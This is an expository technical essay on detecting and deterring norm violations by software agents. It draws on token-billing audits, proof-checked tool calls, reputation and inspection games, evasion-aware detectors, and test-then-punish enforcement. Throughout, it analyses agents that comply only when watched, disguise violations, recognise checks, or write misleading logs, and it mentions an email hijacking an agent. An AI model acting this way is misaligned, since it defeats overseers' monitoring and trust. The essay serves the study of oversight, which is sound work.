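Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, and only the provider sees which tokens the model produced. If the model produced " Morocco" as one token, the provider could report it as " Mor", "oc" and "co" and charge for three.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit based on e-values, the betting scores that also underlie the test by Gauthier and colleagues. The auditor needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. For every text the provider returns, the auditor has the model spell out the same text several times, blocking any token that would lead to different words. It weights the results by how likely the unrestricted model would be to produce them, which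 gives an estimate of the average number of tokens the model uses for that text. The evidence from the i-th text is

Eᵢ = tokens reported − estimated average

and the auditor's wealth after each text is

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ)

where λ sets the size of the bet. For an honest provider, E averages zero, so Ville's inequality applies: an auditor that accuses only when M exceeds 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever accusing an honest provider. With λ at 0.07, a provider that added exactly one token to every bill would take M past 20 after 45 texts, and one that added three would do so after 16. Natural variation in E makes the real times less regular.

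The researchers simulated providers with three small models. The auditor accused no honest providers in 450 audits of up to 100 texts each, and it detected the dishonest ones after fewer than about 70 texts. The 5% limit holds only if 1 + λE never becomes negative for an honest provider. The researchers chose λ from a sample of 400 honest outputs and left a 10% margin, so the limit could fail if later outputs are far more extreme than those in the sample.

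Unlike an observer in the queue, the auditor can calculate what honest billing looks like for each text instead of assuming a slip rate. The auditor can also use bills that customers have saved, including those from before the provider knew about the audit. But the audit tests only how the provider splits a given text into tokens, so a provider that made its model write longer answers would pass.

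### Replacing inference with proof

An agent may also hand over a program for someone else to run. No method can decide for every program whether running it will break a given rule. In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier attaches a proof that the program is safe and the recipient checks the proof before running it. The check is mechanical, though finding the proof can be hard.

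Ciliberto and colleagues apply the idea to tool calls. The parties first write a contract in a formal language, including a condition C that must hold at all times. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. Each tool comes with a model of everything that might happen when the agent uses it. Before a call can run, the agent must prove that

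for every s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, and every s′ that the call might lead to from s, s′ satisfies C

where s and s′ are states, meaning possible descriptions of everything relevant to the contract. The agent must also prove that the tool's model covers the call, because otherwise the statement could be true simply for lack of any predicted outcome. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is correct.

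In the travel example, the contract caps spending at €2,000 including fees, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent belongs to a travel agency and tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel's rating is 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking never happens. If a malicious email persuades the agent to send the passport elsewhere, there is no valid proof for that action either, and the passport isn't sent. The Airlock can stop both actions without detecting that the email is an attack or why the agent prefers the hotel.

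An observer using this system doesn't have to estimate a prior, a slip rate or a detection time. In the queue, the Airlock would control access to the processor, and a counterpart that had just run could not claim the next slot while the observer was waiting. Even accidental refusals would stop. But the observer could not use the counterpart's perfect record to predict how it would behave without the Airlock.

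The guarantee depends on the tool models instead of the agent. If a payment service charges a fee that its model leaves out, the agent can have a valid proof and still exceed the budget. The agent must also find each proof before the information it relies on is out of date. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their definitions and theorems by computer, but they haven't tested whether agents can complete useful work this way with a reasonable amount of resources.

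The parties also can't turn every norm into a formal condition. It is easy to specify a budget, a list of approved recipients or the order of turns in a queue precisely, but hard to specify "choose a hotel that suits the family". For such clauses, the parties can appoint an expert, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The Airlock then enforces that verdict, so a hotel that words its description to get a favorable verdict can satisfy the clause without suiting the family.

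Even precise conditions can miss what the parties want. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but doesn't require their dates to match, permits a useless trip. Unwritten norms, like the ones a newcomer has to learn by watching others, can't go into a contract until someone works out what they are. A contract may also harm people who never agreed to it, and the Airlock would still enforce it.

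Duties to act are difficult for a different reason. The Airlock can stop an agent from sending a passport to a stranger, but it can't make the agent look for a hotel. In the travel contract, the agency receives its €300 fee only after its agent proves it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. If the agent doesn't prove this within 30 days, the Airlock returns the money to the family, but they still don't have a trip.

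## What can be inferred about a counterpart that knows it is being watched?

An agent inside the Airlock has a clean record because it can't break its contract, but an agent that knows someone is watching can produce an equally clean record by choice. In strategic compliance, the agent complies only while a good record benefits it more than a violation would. A sincere agent would keep complying even when it could gain more from a violation.

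Suppose a counterpart in the job queue plans to behave exactly as a compliant agent would, including making the same slips, until a job arrives that is valuable enough to break the norm for. Until then, it gives every action the same probability as π₀ does, so each likelihood ratio is 1, and the product of a thousand of them is also 1. An observer that started with a 0.8 probability of sincerity still has 0.8. Observing more contests of the same kind can't help, so the observer needs another kind of information, such as what the counterpart had at stake.

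### Refusing only when it pays most

A less patient counterpart might refuse to yield in the 5% of contests where the slot is worth most to it, and yield in all the others. It refuses exactly as often as an honest agent that slips in 5% of contests. If the observer can see what each slot is worth to the counterpart, it can tell them apart:

| What the observer sees | Strategic agent | Honest agent | Likelihood ratio |
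|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a high-value contest | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| Yield in a high-value contest | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| Refusal in an ordinary contest | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| Yield in an ordinary contest | 100% | 95% | 1.05 |

One high-value refusal lowers the probability of honesty from 0.8 to 0.17, and a second lowers it to 0.01. Two refusals multiply the observer's betting wealth by 400, which exceeds the threshold of 100 that limits false alarms to 1%. One contest in 20 is high-value, so the observer waits 40 contests on average to see two high-value ones.

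Because the table contains zeros, the counterpart could permanently rule out this exact hypothesis by refusing once in an ordinary contest. The observer does better to test a looser hypothesis, such as an agent that refuses in 90% of high-value contests and 1% of ordinary ones. A high-value refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 18, and an ordinary one only divides the odds of strategic behaviour by five.

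If only the counterpart knows the stakes, an observer can learn nothing from the refusal rate. Both agents refuse in 5% of contests, and if valuable jobs arrive at random, both produce the same pattern of refusals, so every action has a ratio of 1.

The distinction matters even though the observer loses the same number of slots to either agent today. If the counterpart takes on more urgent work and 30% of its contests become that valuable, the strategic agent will refuse in 30% of contests, while the honest one will still refuse in 5%.

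### Imitating a trustworthy partner

Economists explain such behaviour with reputation models, in which an agent has a hidden type and others judge the type from its actions. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed how long a self-interested agent may keep imitating another type. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets a, which is more than 1, and the other gets b, which is less than 0.

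If both players are known to be self-interested and know which round is the last, they defect in every round. In the last round, cooperating can't affect how the other player treats them later, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Now suppose that the second player gives a small probability q to the first being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move. A self-interested first player has good reason to imitate that type. One unprovoked defection would expose it, and both would defect from then on, so defecting could earn it at most a over the rest of the game. Imitation can earn about 1 in every remaining round in which the partner cooperates. Kreps and colleagues prove that the first player imitates tit-for-tat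 with certainty as long as the number of rounds left is greater than

(2a − 4b + 2q) / q

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, this comes to 72. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the self-interested player acts exactly like the tit-for-tat type for the first 928, and its partner's estimate stays at 10% throughout those rounds. It may imitate that type for longer, because the bound is loose. With the same payoffs and a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, a related bound allows for defections in the last ten rounds, although the player should defect only in the last.

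The imitation can continue even after it stops deceiving anyone. Suppose the second player knows that its partner is self-interested, but the partner isn't sure whether the second player knows this. The partner keeps imitating in the hope of deceiving the second player, which acts as if deceived because it earns more that way. Long cooperation is then poor evidence even of what the two players believe about each other.

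These results assume that both players see every move and know when the game ends. They also depend on which type the second player suspects its partner to be. Kreps and colleagues find that if the suspected type instead simply enjoys mutual cooperation, cooperation requires each player to suspect that the other is that type.

### Why a noisy record wears a reputation down

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied a long-lived player that meets a series of partners, each of whom plays only once. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, restate their result with a small game. It can describe a repair service that works carefully or carelessly for customers who place large or small orders:

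| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | Service 2, customer 3 | Service 0, customer 2 |
| Careless work | Service 3, customer 0 | Service 1, customer 1 |

Careless work always earns the service 1 more than careful work, so in a single meeting the customer expects carelessness and places a small order. If the service could commit to careful work, customers would place large orders and it would earn 2. Fudenberg and Levine showed that a sufficiently patient service can earn almost that much on average without such a commitment, provided customers think it might be a type that always works carefully. When customers doubt its care, careful work tends to produce results that reduce the doubt. The small orders it receives until then have little effect on a patient service's average earnings.

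Cripps and colleagues ask what happens later if customers see only results, which depend partly on luck. For example, careful work might succeed 90% of the time and careless work 50%. They prove that if the service is in fact self-interested, the probability customers assign to it being the careful type eventually falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium of the game.

This happens because customers' beliefs settle as the record grows, so one more failure hardly changes them. A careless job then barely hurts the service's reputation and still earns it an extra 1. The service is careless often enough for the failures to add up, and customers learn that it is self-interested. Customers also couldn't rely on the self-interested service to be careful every time. If they were certain it would be, they would blame any failure on bad luck and keep ordering as before, and the service would have no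 reason to take care.

The theorem requires that every result be possible after both careful and careless work, and that long-run success rates differ between the two. Customers must also have a single best response to the careful type, and careful work must not be in the service's interest in a one-off meeting. If customers could see the work itself, one careless job would expose the service, and fear of exposure could keep it careful forever. But this exception does not apply if the trustworthy type sometimes acts at random. An honest agent in the queue slips in 5% of contests, so a single refusal does not prove that an agent is dishonest, even if the observer sees every action.

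A reputation for yielding in ordinary contests does not erode in this way. If the observer claims its turn, the counterpart gets 1 by yielding and 0 by refusing, so it can keep the reputation indefinitely. The theorem applies to norms that require a sacrifice each time, such as yielding despite a deadline. Its main version assumes short-lived partners, but Cripps and colleagues also give conditions under which it holds for a long-lived observer.

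Cripps and colleagues' result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's because the two concern different things. Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' initial doubt and consider how much a very patient service earns over its whole life. Cripps and colleagues fix the service's patience and consider the distant future, when its reputation has become too small to be worth protecting. The same service may therefore do careful work for early customers and careless work for later ones. Cripps and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine when this change comes, and customers learn the service's type from its lapses, too late for the customers those lapses harmed.

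A reputation can last if something keeps renewing uncertainty about the agent's type. With software agents, this may happen by accident, since an operator can replace the model behind an agent at any time. Customers then have reason to keep responding to recent results, and the agent has reason to keep those results good.

### When the violator chooses how to violate

In these reputation models, the observer can only decide how to respond to the record, while in inspection games it can also choose a test. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to arms-control studies in the 1960s and treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. In an ordinary test the alternative hypothesis is fixed, but an inspected party that knows the test can choose the form of violation that the test is least likely to detect.

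Nuclear inspectors face this problem when they check whether material has gone missing. At the end of each period, they add the material that arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with the measured closing stock. A gap might come from measurement error or theft. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) models an operator that wants to divert a fixed amount and decides how much to take in each period, and an inspector that chooses which patterns of gaps should trigger an alarm.

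Suppose each stock measurement has a typical error of 1 kg, the records of arrivals and departures are exact, and the operator takes 1 kg in each of four periods. If the inspector tests each period separately and limits the overall false-alarm rate to 5%, its chance of detecting the theft is at most about 25%. If it tests the total gap over all four periods, the chance is 88%. The 1 kg losses add up, while most of the measurement errors cancel out, because one period's closing stock is the next one's opening stock. The operator can't reduce this chance by changing how much it takes in each period, since the total is still 4 kg.

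If early detection has no special value, the inspector's equilibrium strategy is to test the total. Avenhaus and Zamir derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which a threshold on the likelihood ratio detects the most violations for a given false-alarm rate. When the timing of detection matters and the operator can abandon a theft halfway because the gaps look suspicious, the equations are so complex that they can only be solved numerically.

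The best test therefore depends on what the violator wants. A counterpart in the queue that needs 20 extra slots by the end of the month can spread its refusals out, but it can't hide how many there are, so the observer should count them all. A counterpart that wants only the most valuable slots can match an honest agent's total number of refusals, so counting them won't expose it.

High compliance can also be exactly what agents without scruples would produce. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out the equilibrium for ticket inspections on public transport:

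share of passengers checked = fare / fine

share of passengers who don't pay = cost of a check / fine

If the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.20, inspectors in this model check 5% of passengers, and 98% of passengers pay even though they care only about money. If the fare doubled, inspectors would check twice as many people, but 98% would still pay. The compliance rate depends on the inspector's costs, so an observer can't use it to infer how tempted or how honest the passengers are.

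In equilibrium, fines from fare dodgers exactly cover the cost of ticket checks. In Munich, according to a 1997 newspaper report, fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. If so, the inspectors' records understated the number of violations.

Inspectors can do better by committing in advance. In an arms-control version of the game, Avenhaus shows that if the inspector credibly announces a strict enough test, the prospect of punishment makes a violation no better than compliance, and the inspected state complies. The inspector can still keep the timing of inspections secret. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) finds that when an inspector with a limited number of inspections commits to a random schedule, the other party acts legally as long as inspections remain.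 That record doesn't show what the party will do once it knows the last inspection is over.

### Detectors that expect evasion

Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, study a violator that can disguise its behaviour. This attacker knows whether a network user is normal or abnormal and can alter the user's messages before a detector sees them. It wants to avoid detection but incurs a penalty for altering messages (the "lying cost"), equal to λ times the KL divergence between the altered messages and the original ones. The attacker hardly alters anything when λ is large, and faces no penalty when λ is 0.

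A passive detector doesn't know that the attacker exists and uses the ordinary Neyman–Pearson test. The attacker's best reply is to multiply the probability of every message that would raise an alarm by e^(−1/λ), then scale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the detector would have caught an undisguised violator with probability D, it now succeeds with probability

D × e^(−1/λ) / (D × e^(−1/λ) + 1 − D)

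In a single contest in the queue, a test that allows 5% false alarms raises one whenever the counterpart refuses. An undisguised non-compliant agent refuses 40% of the time. The formula gives its refusal rate when it disguises itself, and the table adds the upper bound on the average wait for a sequential test with a 1% false-alarm limit:

| λ | Refusal rate | Wait if the observer expects 40% | Wait if the observer expects the disguised rate |
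|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 40% | 12 contests | 12 contests |
| 1 | 20% | 165 contests | 44 contests |
| 0.5 | 8% | Probably no alarm | 540 contests |

The observer that expects 40% treats every yield as good evidence of compliance, so the many yields outweigh the few refusals, but the observer that anticipates the disguise gives each yield less weight. At λ = 0.2, the counterpart would refuse only 0.4% of the time, far less often than an honest agent. If an observer expected this, a clean record of 99 yields in a row could be enough to make it suspicious.

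These waits assume the disguise stays fixed, but a real counterpart would adapt to the new test. Hu and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium between attacker and detector. Their proactive detector calculates the posterior probability that the user is normal, taking the attacker's strategy into account, and raises an alarm if it falls below a limit. The attacker responds by mixing normal and abnormal behaviour. This makes the likelihood ratio constant over a range of messages, which keeps the posterior exactly at the limit and leaves the detector undecided about whether to raise an alarm. The attacker also alters normal users' messages, which makes false alarms more likely and forces the detector to be more cautious.

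Anticipating evasion still helps. In the researchers' numerical example, the proactive detector caught more abnormal users than the passive one at the same false-alarm rate, though fewer than it would have without an attacker. It also did better over most of the range than a robust detector, which is designed for the worst distortion within fixed limits but doesn't learn from the attacker's messages.

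The example's starting rates come from a standard set of simulated network records, in which about 97% of abnormal users' log-ins failed, compared with 29% of normal users'. The evasion came from the equilibrium formulas, so the example shows how the model behaves but doesn't test the detector on attackers who were trying to evade it.

In the example with repeated messages, both detectors approached perfect accuracy because the attacker's disguise reduced its payoff every time. Hu and colleagues find that if disguise doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff and the detector needs strong evidence before it acts, the detector never raises an alarm in equilibrium. A counterpart with private stakes is in a similar position, because it can move its refusals to the most valuable contests without losing anything or changing what the observer can see.

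### Testing at the right stakes

An observer can weaken such a disguise by learning roughly which contests are valuable, even if it doesn't know the value of every slot. If it knows that the high-value contests all fall within a fraction f of all contests, a refusal within that fraction has a likelihood ratio of 1/f. Suppose the counterpart's valuable jobs all fall in the last week of the month, which accounts for a quarter of its contests. The strategic agent then refuses in 20% of that week's contests and the honest one in 5%, so each refusal has a ratio of 4.

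This assumes that honest slips are unrelated to the stakes, which may be false. Urgent jobs tend to arrive when the system is busy, which is also when messages are late and records are out of date. If an honest agent slips in 15% of high-value contests, a refusal in such a contest has a ratio of only 6.7, and two refusals multiply the observer's wealth by 44 instead of 400. An observer that ignored this would accuse honest agents more often than its limit allows. The observer can estimate the slip rate from other agents that work under the same load but have nothing to gain by refusing.

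The observer must also measure the stakes as the counterpart sees them. A job that looks routine to the observer may decide whether the counterpart's operator keeps a large customer. As with probes, a record of yielding at one level of stakes doesn't rule out that the counterpart is waiting for higher stakes before it stops yielding.

### Checks that the counterpart can't recognise

A random check is useful only if the counterpart can't tell when it is happening. Suppose that a non-compliant agent refuses 40% of the time when it thinks nobody is looking, but copies an honest agent, with its 5% of refusals, whenever it recognises a check. The observer sees only the checked contests:

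| Share of checks that the counterpart recognises | Refusal rate during checks | Upper bound on the average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 12 checks |
| 50% | 22.5% | 34 checks |
| 90% | 8.5% | 480 checks |
| 99% | 5.35% | 37,000 checks |

The bounds assume that the observer knows how many checks the counterpart recognises and bets accordingly. If the counterpart recognises all of them, no number of checks is enough. Halving the share it recognises can therefore help far more than doubling the number of checks.

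It is safest to decide on a check after the counterpart has acted. For example, the observer could pick one refusal in four at random and ask for the records of the job that the counterpart ran instead of yielding. That job is always among the most valuable 5% if the agent is strategic, but only 5% of the time if it is honest. Finding a job in the top 5% therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 20, the same as if the observer could see the stakes from the start. Two such findings would take about 160 contests on average, since the counterpart refuses in one contest in 20 and the observer audits a quarter of the refusals.

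The observer chooses which refusals to audit only after the counterpart has acted, so the counterpart can't avoid these audits by recognising them. But the audits require the counterpart to keep records that it can't forge, and to agree to show them. An agent that writes its own logs could describe every job as routine.

### Signals that a sincere agent can afford

A counterpart can also volunteer evidence by doing something expensive. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) analyses what an agent reveals by choosing to enter an expensive test. In the paper's main example, a drug company decides whether to pay C for a clinical trial and earns R if the regulator approves the drug. The probability that an ineffective drug passes is at most τ, and the regulator announces τ in advance.

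If the reward is fixed and the company cares only about its average profit, it runs the trial when R times the probability of approval is at least C. With τ at 5%, a company that knows its drug is ineffective will enter only if the reward is at least 20 times the cost. More generally, a company that enters must believe that its drug is ineffective with a probability of at most

(1 − C/R) / (1 − τ)

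When the reward is twice the cost, this is 53%. The regulator therefore learns something about the company's private beliefs before seeing any results. Shi and colleagues extend the analysis to uncertain rewards and companies that dislike risk.

The observer in the queue could charge for a trial of ten contests, which the counterpart passes if it refuses no more than once. Compliant agents pass 91% of the time, and agents that consistently refuse 40% of the time pass 4.6% of the time. If passing is worth 10 and the trial costs 1, a compliant agent expects to earn 9.1 before the fee and a non-compliant one 0.46, so only the compliant agent has reason to enter.

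But unlike a drug, an agent can try harder during its trial. A strategic agent can yield in all ten contests, collect the reward and start refusing afterwards, so its willingness to pay the fee doesn't show whether it is sincere. For the signal to work, an insincere agent must lose more by sending it than a sincere one does. The counterpart could, for example, give the scheduler permanent control over who runs next. A sincere agent would lose little by this, while a strategic one would lose every future chance to take a valuable slot. The signal is less clear if sincere agents also have reasons to refuse, such as emergencies that the scheduler wouldn't recognise.

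Repeated sacrifices can also narrow the range of later gains that would explain a strategic agent's behavior. Suppose the counterpart yields in five contests, giving up a gain of 3 each time, or 15 in total. A rational agent would do this for selfish reasons only if it expected at least 15 in return, from staying trusted, from a later violation, or from both. If the observer knows that the counterpart could gain no more than 10 in these ways, self-interest doesn't explain its behavior. But the observer must know the largest gain the counterpart could hope for, which could be the whole balance of a payment account if the counterpart has access to one.

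## Can statistical tests hold self-interested agents to an agreement?

An observer that can't tell a sincere agent from a strategic one may still rely on both if it can make violations unprofitable. The usual way is to threaten to stop cooperating with any agent that seems to have broken the agreement. The threat works only if the agents expect to keep interacting and would lose something if cooperation ended.

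The job queue needs little enforcement of this kind, since a counterpart that expects the observer to claim its turn earns more by yielding. But suppose the two agents also share a database that slows down under heavy use. They agree that each will hold back in 95% of rounds and may run heavy queries in the other 5%, for emergencies that only that agent can see. If both keep the agreement, each earns an average of 0.6 per round. An agent can earn at most 1 in a round, by running heavy queries while the other holds back. If both always run heavy queries, each earns 0.2 per round. Holding back has the same probability as yielding in the queue, so the earlier tests apply unchanged.

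### Grim trigger

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation round after round. They usually care less about later payoffs than about immediate ones. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 captures this by multiplying a payoff t rounds from now by δᵗ. The discount factor can also be the probability that another round follows each one, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ).

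A player using grim trigger cooperates until someone deviates and then never cooperates again. In the database, both agents would run heavy queries from then on. Neither could do better by holding back alone, so the punishment is itself an equilibrium. An agent that deviates earns 1 in the current round and 0.2 in every later one. The current round has a weight of 1 − δ and all later rounds together have a weight of δ, so deviating doesn't pay if

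(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.2 ≤ 0.6

which holds when δ is at least 0.5. The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each of them at least as well off as under the punishment.

Grim trigger requires each player to see whether the others kept the agreement. The database agreement specifies probabilities, but each agent sees only one action per round, and a single heavy query, like a single refusal in the queue, doesn't prove a violation. If agents using grim trigger treated every heavy query as a deviation, two compliant agents would stop cooperating after about ten rounds on average.

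This is a case of imperfect monitoring. Monitoring is public if all players see the same signals, and private if each sees its own.

### Price wars, reviews and the folk theorem

An early answer came from the study of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit production to keep the price high. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly produced more than agreed, or only that demand was weak. The firms keep to the agreement as long as the price stays above a threshold. If it falls below, they all compete for several periods and then cooperate again.

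In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know this. They still have to carry out each price war, because otherwise a firm could cheat without penalty.

In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) lets evidence build up before anyone acts on it. An employer sees whether a worker's tasks succeed but not how hard the worker tries. The employer pays a fixed wage for a set number of periods and then counts the successes. If the worker has met a quota, a new review period begins. If not, the two stop cooperating for a fixed time before starting another review period.

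In the database example, the observer might review 100 rounds at a time and require the counterpart to hold back in at least 90. A compliant agent would fail about 1.1% of reviews, and one that runs heavy queries 40% of the time would fail almost all of them. This quota leaves a margin of five rounds below the expected 95. Radner lets the margin grow with the length of the review, faster than random variation but more slowly than the review itself. With 10,000 rounds, a margin of 158 is about seven times the typical random variation, yet it allows fewer than two extra heavy queries per 100 rounds. Long reviews therefore produce few false alarms and allow little cheating, but they delay punishment, so the agents must be more patient.

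A quota also affects behaviour within each review. A counterpart that has held back in the first 90 rounds can run heavy queries in the last ten without penalty, and one that has already missed the quota has no reason to hold back. Radner suggests rewarding successes beyond the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls.

In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for imperfect public monitoring. Patient players can sustain almost any reasonable payoffs if the signals let them statistically distinguish one player's deviations from another's. They can then make the likely deviator worse off and the others better off, instead of harming everyone as a price war does. The proof shows that suitable strategies exist but doesn't give players a simple procedure to follow.

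### Test, then punish

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical test into grim trigger. The paper cites auditors and anti-doping agencies as existing examples of this approach. Under the Athlete Biological Passport, for instance, officials track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions when the record becomes too unlikely for a clean athlete.

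The players first agree on a probability for each action. After every round, they test whether each player's actions so far fit the agreed probabilities. They keep to the agreement unless a test rejects, in which case they all switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Everyone sees the same actions and uses the same tests, so they all switch at the same time.

The test must meet two conditions:

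1. **Few false punishments:** if everyone keeps the agreement, the chance that the test ever rejects a given player is at most γ/N, where N is the number of players. The chance that punishment ever begins is then at most γ.
2. **Finite detection time:** if a player's probabilities differ from the agreed ones by at least ε, the test rejects after a finite number of rounds on average.

With two possible actions, ε is the difference in how often the player takes one of them. The test can ignore deviations smaller than ε because, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the player gains at most ε per round from them.

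Capitaine and colleagues prove that a test with these properties makes the agreement an approximate equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Each player earns between (1 − γ) times the agreed payoff and the full amount, and none can gain more than ε + γ by deviating in a way the test covers.

Their first test uses the same betting scores, or e-values, as the sequential tests in the queue. The observer doesn't need to guess how the counterpart might deviate, because it bets according to the counterpart's own record. Before each round, it estimates the probability of each action as

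(times the counterpart has taken it + 1) / (rounds so far + number of possible actions)

The observer then multiplies its wealth by the estimated probability of the action that occurs, divided by the agreed probability. With two players and γ at 5%, it rejects the hypothesis that the counterpart is following the agreement when its wealth reaches 2/0.05 = 40. If four of the counterpart's first ten actions are heavy queries, the observer's wealth is 94, above the threshold. An observer that had bet on 40% from the start would have 260, so learning the deviation along the way weakens the evidence but doesn't prevent detection here.

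Like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, this one counts a spotless record as a violation. A player that never ran a heavy query would trigger permanent punishment after 173 rounds. The players could avoid this by agreeing on a 5% limit instead and testing whether it was exceeded.

### How patient the agents must be

Under test-then-punish, a deviator keeps its gains until the test detects it. Write τ for the average detection time. If the deviator earns the best possible payoff until then and the punishment payoff afterwards, deviating doesn't pay when

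δ^τ ≥ [best payoff − (1 − γ) × agreed payoff] / (best payoff − punishment payoff)

With γ at 5%, the right-hand side for the database is (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.54. The required discount factor is this number's τ-th root:

| Average detection time | Required discount factor | Rounds the agents must expect to play |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate (perfect monitoring) | 0.5 | 2 |
| 12 rounds | 0.95 | 20 |
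| 257 rounds | 0.998 | 410 |

The last column treats the discount factor as the chance of another round. The detection times are illustrative assumptions. They match the upper bounds for counterparts in the queue that yield 60% and 90% of the time, but the observer in that case knew which deviation to bet on and limited false alarms to 1%.

The detection time that Capitaine and colleagues can guarantee for their own test is much longer. Their bound is

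τ ≤ 10 × log(1/γ) / ε² + C × (1 + |log w|) / ε⁵

where w is the smallest probability in the agreement and C is a constant whose value they don't give. For a counterpart that runs heavy queries 40% of the time instead of 5%, the first term alone is about 245 rounds. For one that runs them 10% of the time, it is about 12,000. The theorem therefore proves that patient agents can sustain the agreement, but the bound is too loose to tell a designer how patient real agents need to be.

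The patience condition is also stricter than small deviations require, because it assumes the deviator earns 1 in every round until the test catches it. A counterpart that runs heavy queries in 10% of rounds instead of 5% can gain at most 0.05 per round. If it earns 0.65 for 257 rounds, a discount factor of about 0.993 is enough to deter it, so the agents need to expect only about 150 rounds instead of 410.

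The observer may not know how patient its counterpart is. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium for every sufficiently high discount factor. This requirement makes it hard to enforce agreements to choose actions with set probabilities. A player willingly chooses at random only if its options are equally good, and a change in its patience can make one better. The paper finds that this restriction matters more as monitoring gets worse, because random choices become more important. Capitaine and colleagues don't need the options to be exactly equal, because they accept an approximate equilibrium, in which players may pass up small gains.

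### Deviations that change over time

The guarantee on detection time covers only stationary deviations, in which a player uses the same wrong probabilities in every round. No test can be guaranteed to detect every pattern of behaviour quickly. As in the queue, a counterpart can delay detection by building up a good record first. Two heavy queries in the first two rounds are enough to trigger punishment, but after 1,000 rounds with 50 heavy queries, triggering it takes about 30 in a row.

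For the same reason, the strategy is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, which would require following it to be best after any history. A player whose record is unusually good by chance may do better to start cheating.

Capitaine and colleagues' second version divides the game into batches of equal length. At the end of each batch, the players compare each action's frequency with its agreed probability, and they punish permanently if the difference exceeds a tolerance. Evidence from earlier batches doesn't count, so a player can't offset later violations with earlier compliance.

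The batch test works against any pattern of deviation because a player can pass only if its actions in the batch have nearly the agreed frequencies, which limits what it can gain without being caught. It can still gain a little by taking its most profitable actions early in the batch, when discounting reduces their payoffs least. The limit on gains depends on payoffs being the same in every round. If some rounds are worth much more than others, a player can save its permitted heavy queries for those rounds and pass every test, like the queue agent that refuses only when the slot is most valuable.

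The resulting strategy is approximately subgame-perfect, except after some improbable histories. The proof uses very long batches. For two players with two actions each, and a limit of 0.1 on what anyone can gain by deviating, each batch has about 1.1 million rounds. At one round per second, a batch would take 13 days, and the players would have to expect to share the database for more than five years. Shorter batches might also work.

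The batch version also doesn't limit the chance of false punishment over the whole game. Capitaine and colleagues prove that compliant players who agreed to randomize their actions will eventually punish one another with certainty, because each batch can produce a false alarm and the batches never end. In the example with 100-round reviews, where a compliant agent fails 1.1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 50% after 60 reviews and 99% after 400. With suitable settings, the false alarm usually comes so late that it hardly reduces the players' discounted payoffs.

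A designer therefore has to choose between a bound on false punishment and protection against counterparts that change their behaviour. Capitaine and colleagues suggest the anytime version, which tests continuously, when fairness matters or players dislike risk. But this version doesn't cover counterparts that adapt to the test, as any strategic agent may.

### After a false alarm

A 5% limit on false punishment has little effect on the average payoff, which remains at least 0.57 in the database example, but the few pairs punished by mistake bear the entire loss. Among 1,000 pairs of compliant agents, up to 50 could earn 0.2 per round instead of 0.6 for as long as they share the database. In a larger group, everyone suffers when one member's test rejects, although the test identifies whose actions caused the rejection.

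As in a price war, if both agents follow the strategy, every punishment is a false alarm, and both would prefer to start again. But if they expected to forgive each other at once, a deviator would lose nothing, and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter anyone. The punishment must last long enough to cancel what a deviator gains, but it doesn't have to be permanent.

Suppose that detection takes 12 rounds and a deviator earns 1 in each of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, 14 rounds of punishment are enough to make the deviation unprofitable. Each agent then loses 5.25 from a false alarm, discounted to the start of the punishment, compared with 40 if the punishment is permanent. With a discount factor of 0.95, the punishment has to last 38 rounds, and at 0.94 even permanent punishment isn't enough.

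The agents can therefore use shorter punishments if they are patient or detect violations quickly. But shorter punishments change the statistical guarantee. If the observer resets its wealth to 1 and resumes testing after each punishment, every restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so a false alarm becomes likely over a long enough relationship. The agents accept more false alarms, but each one does less harm because the punishment is shorter.

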